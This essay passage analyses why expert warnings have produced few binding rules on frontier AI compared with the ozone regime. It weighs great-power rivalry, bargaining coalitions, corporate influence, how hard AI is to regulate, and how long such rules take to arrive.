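The political scientist Daniel Drezner has a broader theory that does not require the two countries to be enemies. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he argues that agreement among great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. Great powers here are governments with large markets, because companies everywhere will follow their rules in order to sell there. He also argues that enthusiasts were wrong to expect epistemic communities, among other groups, to constrain such states.

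Whether great powers agree on common rules depends mainly on adjustment costs, the costs to their own companies and workers of switching to new rules. Global trade increases the rewards of common rules but does little to reduce these costs. When great powers disagree, Drezner expects either rival standards, as with genetically modified crops, or what he calls "sham standards", which are vague and unenforceable. Most AI declarations fit the second category quite well.

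His case of drug patents is the most discouraging for AI experts. Health campaigners appeared to win in 2001, when governments issued the Doha Declaration endorsing flexible patent enforcement to protect public health. The United States and the EU then narrowed that flexibility, and the United States signed bilateral trade agreements with stricter patent terms. Governments kept the language of public health and used it for their own aims. Something similar happened to the phrase "AI safety", which governments adopted in 2023 and Britain and the United States later dropped from the names of their institutes.

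Rival camps have also begun to form. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement in June 2026 in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. The next month, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither camp has yet written standards for frontier models, so these are at most signs of rival standards. Bach (2007), reviewing Drezner's *All Politics Is Global*, expected agreement to become harder as China and India joined the United States and the EU as economic great powers.

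Under Drezner's theory, united experts should achieve little until the great powers want the same thing, and once they do, rules should follow even if the experts are divided. The AI record is consistent with the first prediction. Nobody can test the second yet, because the United States, China and the EU have never all wanted the same binding rule for frontier AI.

Drezner's theory is weaker at explaining governments' preferences. It traces them to domestic interests, and Bach notes that it rests on few cases. American officials came to want a strong ozone treaty partly because scientists had persuaded them. Drezner's theory can explain why a treaty became possible once Washington and Brussels moved closer together, and Haas's can explain part of that movement. The two theories conflict only if experts never change a great power's preferences, and the ozone case suggests that experts sometimes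 do.

A government with a large market can also act alone. Any company that wants European customers has to follow the AI Act, so the EU has regulated American developers without a treaty. This is less than the global agreement that many safety experts want, but more than "necessary and sufficient" might suggest.

### Who has to agree

James Sebenius, a bargaining scholar who had worked on the American delegation to the law of the sea negotiations, made a friendly but damaging criticism of Haas's theory in the special issue that launched it. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* (Sebenius, 1992), he argues that experts ultimately influence a treaty through bargaining, and that Haas's approach has practically no theory of bargaining.

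Sebenius starts from the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Experts can change what the parties believe about this set, for example by showing a government that it would suffer from a problem it had thought was someone else's. He therefore describes an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" who want a particular policy and have to recruit others until they form a winning coalition, meaning one with enough supporters to make the policy effective. Opponents may be able to prevent this by forming a blocking coalition.

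He defines a coalition by its support for a particular set of policy measures. The signatories of the 2023 extinction-risk statement did not meet this definition, however many there were, because they had agreed on a priority rather than on measures. The people who recruited them would have had to seek their support again for each measure.

The size of the coalition that a measure needs also varies widely. To slow frontier development worldwide, supporters would need the cooperation of the American and Chinese governments and probably every company near the frontier, since any of them could undermine the effort by continuing. To pass a disclosure law in California, they needed a majority in the legislature and the governor's signature. Binding rules have appeared where one jurisdiction could act alone, and that condition predicts the results better than the number of experts who signed statements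 or how strongly the statements were worded.

American ozone negotiators had such support at home. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), domestic stakeholders and many in Congress backed their strategy, and senators Al Gore and Tim Wirth were among those urging action. Özçelik (2021), in *Ozone Diplomacy, Ozone Regime Negotiations, and the Arctic*, credits both epistemic communities and coalitions with transforming the ozone regime. AI experts have sympathisers in Congress but not yet a majority for a federal law on frontier models.

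Sebenius observes in a note that parties with different forecasts may both gain from an agreement whose terms depend on what happens. Such agreements could help with AI. Suppose that a company thinks dangerous AI is decades away and a scientist expects it next year. The company should be willing to accept a strict rule that applies only to models with a specified dangerous ability, because it does not expect to build one soon. The if-then commitments in AI companies' safety plans follow this logic.

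This approach has not produced a treaty, probably because the parties would have to agree on a test for the dangerous ability and trust each other to report the result. A company that expects no danger may also fear a false alarm. The parties don't have to agree about the future, but they do have to agree about measurement, which is where AI experts are weakest.

Sebenius's account is hard to falsify because, whenever a proposal fails, someone can say the coalition was too small. To test it, a researcher would have to list the necessary supporters before the decision.

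### Companies that hold the evidence

Chemists outside DuPont could measure chlorine for themselves, but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer lets them. Officials who want to regulate AI companies therefore depend on those companies for much of what they know. If the companies use that dependence to avoid costly rules, officials will listen to experts but reject advice that is expensive to follow.

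Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest. Interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), followed by advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). For example, one interviewee pointed out that OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, while other developers still released such information.

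Several of these methods weaken independent experts in particular. University researchers depend on companies for money and the computing power to study large models. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics. An expert at a research organisation described executives who dismissed outside scientists as "old" and claimed that people who build AI know there is nothing to fear. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have now signed a warning, which makes that last claim harder to defend.

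Companies also have far more people lobbying for them. The study cites a count showing that industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Wei and colleagues say that many companies that publicly support regulation are often much less supportive in private.

If corporate influence is the main obstacle to binding rules, the most expensive parts of a proposal should disappear even when no foreign rival would gain from them. That happened to outside audits. California's legislators left them out of a binding law, and the leading companies later accepted them in a voluntary accord. Neither scientific disagreement nor rivalry with China explains this difference well.

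The study is limited because Wei and colleagues did not choose interviewees at random and contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also looked only for harmful influence and focused on the United States, before any law on general-purpose AI was in force there. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy. Interviewees also named fourteen different goals for AI regulation, so they would not all agree on which outcomes count as capture. For example, someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated could call a weak law good policy.

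Access to officials does not guarantee that companies get the policy they want. One interviewee said that 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. EU negotiators still agreed that December on binding duties for general-purpose models. Lobbying in Washington also cannot explain why China has no binding rules on catastrophic risks, though Chinese officials have their own reasons to protect the country's companies.

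Corporate influence and rivalry with China are hard to separate in the American record, because companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would hand China victory in an "AI arms race". Some of the evidence for rivalry is therefore evidence of lobbying. But companies have not fully captured the US government. It has restricted exports of advanced chips, mainly to compete with China, which limits what American companies can sell. In June 2026, Tanner and colleagues report, President Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The government overrules AI companies when it sees a security advantage, but rarely when the only argument is safety.

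### A harder problem than ozone

Perhaps nobody needed to block the experts, because AI is so much harder to regulate than CFCs that even a willing government would struggle.

| | CFCs and the ozone layer | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the harm | Instruments measured chlorine and ozone, and models estimated what each proposed cut would achieve | Tests measure what current models can do, but nobody can estimate how far a rule would lower the chance of catastrophe |
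| Substitutes | Producers had made progress on them by 1986 | Nothing else does what a more capable model would do |
| Producers | A limited number of chemical companies, led by DuPont | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Cost to the leading state | About $21 billion for the United States, against $3.6 trillion in benefits, on EPA's estimate | No accepted estimate, and limits would hit an industry in which reported private investment in the United States has reached about $110 billion |
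| Checking compliance | Governments added production to imports and subtracted exports | Inspectors could count chips, but cannot see from outside what a data centre is computing |
| Trade measures | Members restricted trade in CFCs, and in products that depended on them, with countries that stayed out | States can restrict chips, but users can copy and download many models |

The comparison does not favour ozone in every row, because the production of frontier AI is very concentrated. The United States and China have roughly 75 and 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's figures quoted by Tanner and colleagues. The two governments could therefore control most frontier development if they agreed, but each also has a veto. Scholefield and colleagues also quote researchers who describe computing power as "detectable, excludable,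 and quantifiable", because it needs physical chips that come from a few suppliers.

A limit on the size of training runs might therefore be enforceable, but a limit on danger would be much harder to enforce. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to a test's wording can greatly alter a model's score. Regulators can measure the size of a training run, but it is only loosely related to the danger they want to prevent.

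The lack of a substitute is probably the most important difference. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell their replacements. An AI company that stops building more capable models has nothing comparable to offer its investors, though it could still sell its existing ones. A system as useful as its competitors and much easier to control would be a substitute. The IDAIS scientists asked for research into systems that are safe by design, and if it succeeded, some companies might support strict rules for the same reason American CFC producers did in 1986.

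Trade measures are also less promising for AI. The Montreal Protocol used them to penalize countries that stayed out, but the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips for competitive reasons. China would gain nothing from joining an AI treaty unless the United States offered to relax those restrictions. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that unilateral regulation is ineffective because many start-ups already use Chinese models, which are cheaper and increasingly competitive. His argument is plausible for rules meant to stop anyone from building dangerous models, but too strong for rules about products sold in a large market.

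If difficulty were the main obstacle, governments with no rival and little industry to protect would still avoid strict limits and would start with duties they can check. The laws passed so far fit this pattern, since they rely on published plans and incident reports. In 2026 the EU also postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI by sixteen months while its transparency rules took effect, although industry pressure could also explain the delay.

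This explanation is incomplete because policy partly determines how hard a technology is to regulate. CFCs also looked hard to regulate in the 1970s, when nobody had measured any ozone loss and substitutes for many uses were not ready. Governments paid for the measurements, and the Montreal Protocol gave companies a reason to develop substitutes faster. Governments could likewise spend much more on ways to verify compliance with AI limits, without requiring anyone to slow down. In "Pacing the Frontier", employees asked for almost exactly this. Difficulty explains why governments have not adopted limits, but not why most of them have done so little to make limits possible.

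### Too little time

The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's 1974 ozone hypothesis. If 2023 is the equivalent starting point for AI, a treaty on the same schedule would arrive in 2036. Calling the AI experts a failure in 2026 would therefore be like calling the ozone scientists a failure in 1977.

The early record on ozone was not very different. By the spring of 1978, less than four years after the ozone-depletion hypothesis, the United States had a law on ozone and a ban on most CFC aerosols, but there were no international limits. Less than four years after the extinction-risk statement, the EU, California and New York have laws on frontier AI, and there are again no international limits. The American aerosol ban was a much stronger measure, since it nearly eliminated a product, while the AI laws govern how companies behave. But the AI experts have not fallen behind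 if the test is whether any government has imposed binding duties.

The comparison with ozone depends on the starting date used for AI. Kalish begins his study in 2015, and the Carnegie Endowment dates the first concerns among Chinese scientists to the late 2010s. Counting from either date, AI experts have had much longer than four years. Governments began to listen in 2023, years after researchers began to warn. For ozone, the warnings and the political attention came close together, because newspapers and Congress took up the hypothesis within a few years.

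Early setbacks do not settle the question either. President Trump revoked the US reporting requirement for frontier models in 2025. But the Reagan administration's delegates similarly cast doubt on the aerosol ban in 1982, five years before the Montreal Protocol, and a historian looking at ozone policy then might have concluded that the experts had lost.

But the Montreal Protocol depended on more than time. Scientists improved their models, companies worked on substitutes, and American officials took up the cause. For AI, evidence has accumulated quickly, but other conditions may be getting worse. Chatham House reports that China's AI investment was set to grow by 48 per cent in 2025, to $98 billion. In Drezner's theory, regulators find it hardest to agree on rules for mature industries, whose companies and workers have the most invested in existing rules. If he is right, each year of delay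 makes an AI treaty harder to reach, and the experts may be losing their best opportunity.

Some of the institutions meant to sustain the effort are also temporary. Participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the UN's scientific panel has a three-year remit and that its Global Dialogue is due to meet only once more. But a treaty required the ozone panels to produce assessments every four years. Waiting for better evidence is more reasonable for experts whose institutions will still exist when it arrives.

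Only the time explanation predicts that the same experts, making much the same arguments, will have more success later. It would lose credibility if the evidence kept getting stronger while governments' positions stayed the same. The incidents of July 2026 were an early test, and by November the American position on binding international rules had not changed. Four months is too short to be decisive, but several more years like 2026 would be harder to reconcile with the explanation.

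### How the explanations fit together

Expert disagreement and the difficulty of the problem are nearly the same explanation. Experts cannot agree on a threshold because nobody can calculate what any threshold would achieve. A reliable way to measure dangerous abilities would reduce both problems, so even people who are sceptical about the risk have good reason to fund research on tests.

Rivalry and corporate influence also reinforce each other, but they matter for different kinds of rule. A limit on how capable models may become would need agreement from at least the United States and China, so rivalry can defeat it even if every company is willing. A country could require outside audits, or make developers let a government institute test new models, without foreign consent and without slowing itself much. When a government declines to require even that, company opposition or dependence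 on foreign developers is a better explanation than rivalry. Britain's lack of a frontier AI law is an example, because its experts agreed on the value of testing and it did not need China's consent to legislate.

The record weakens the strongest version of each claim. The EU and California legislated, so great-power rivalry does not always override expert advice. Companies do not always get their way, since they had to accept the AI Act's duties. Even unanimous experts might have lost on their most demanding proposals, since governments did not act on the more modest request for verification research. The time explanation is the hardest to reject because it yields no firm prediction before the 2030s.

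I think corporate opposition is the main reason there are few binding domestic rules on testing and disclosure. The main obstacles to limits on the most capable models are rivalry between governments and the lack of any agreed way to measure danger. Both would have to be overcome, because governments that trusted each other would still not know what limit to set, and a perfect test might not stop rivals from racing.
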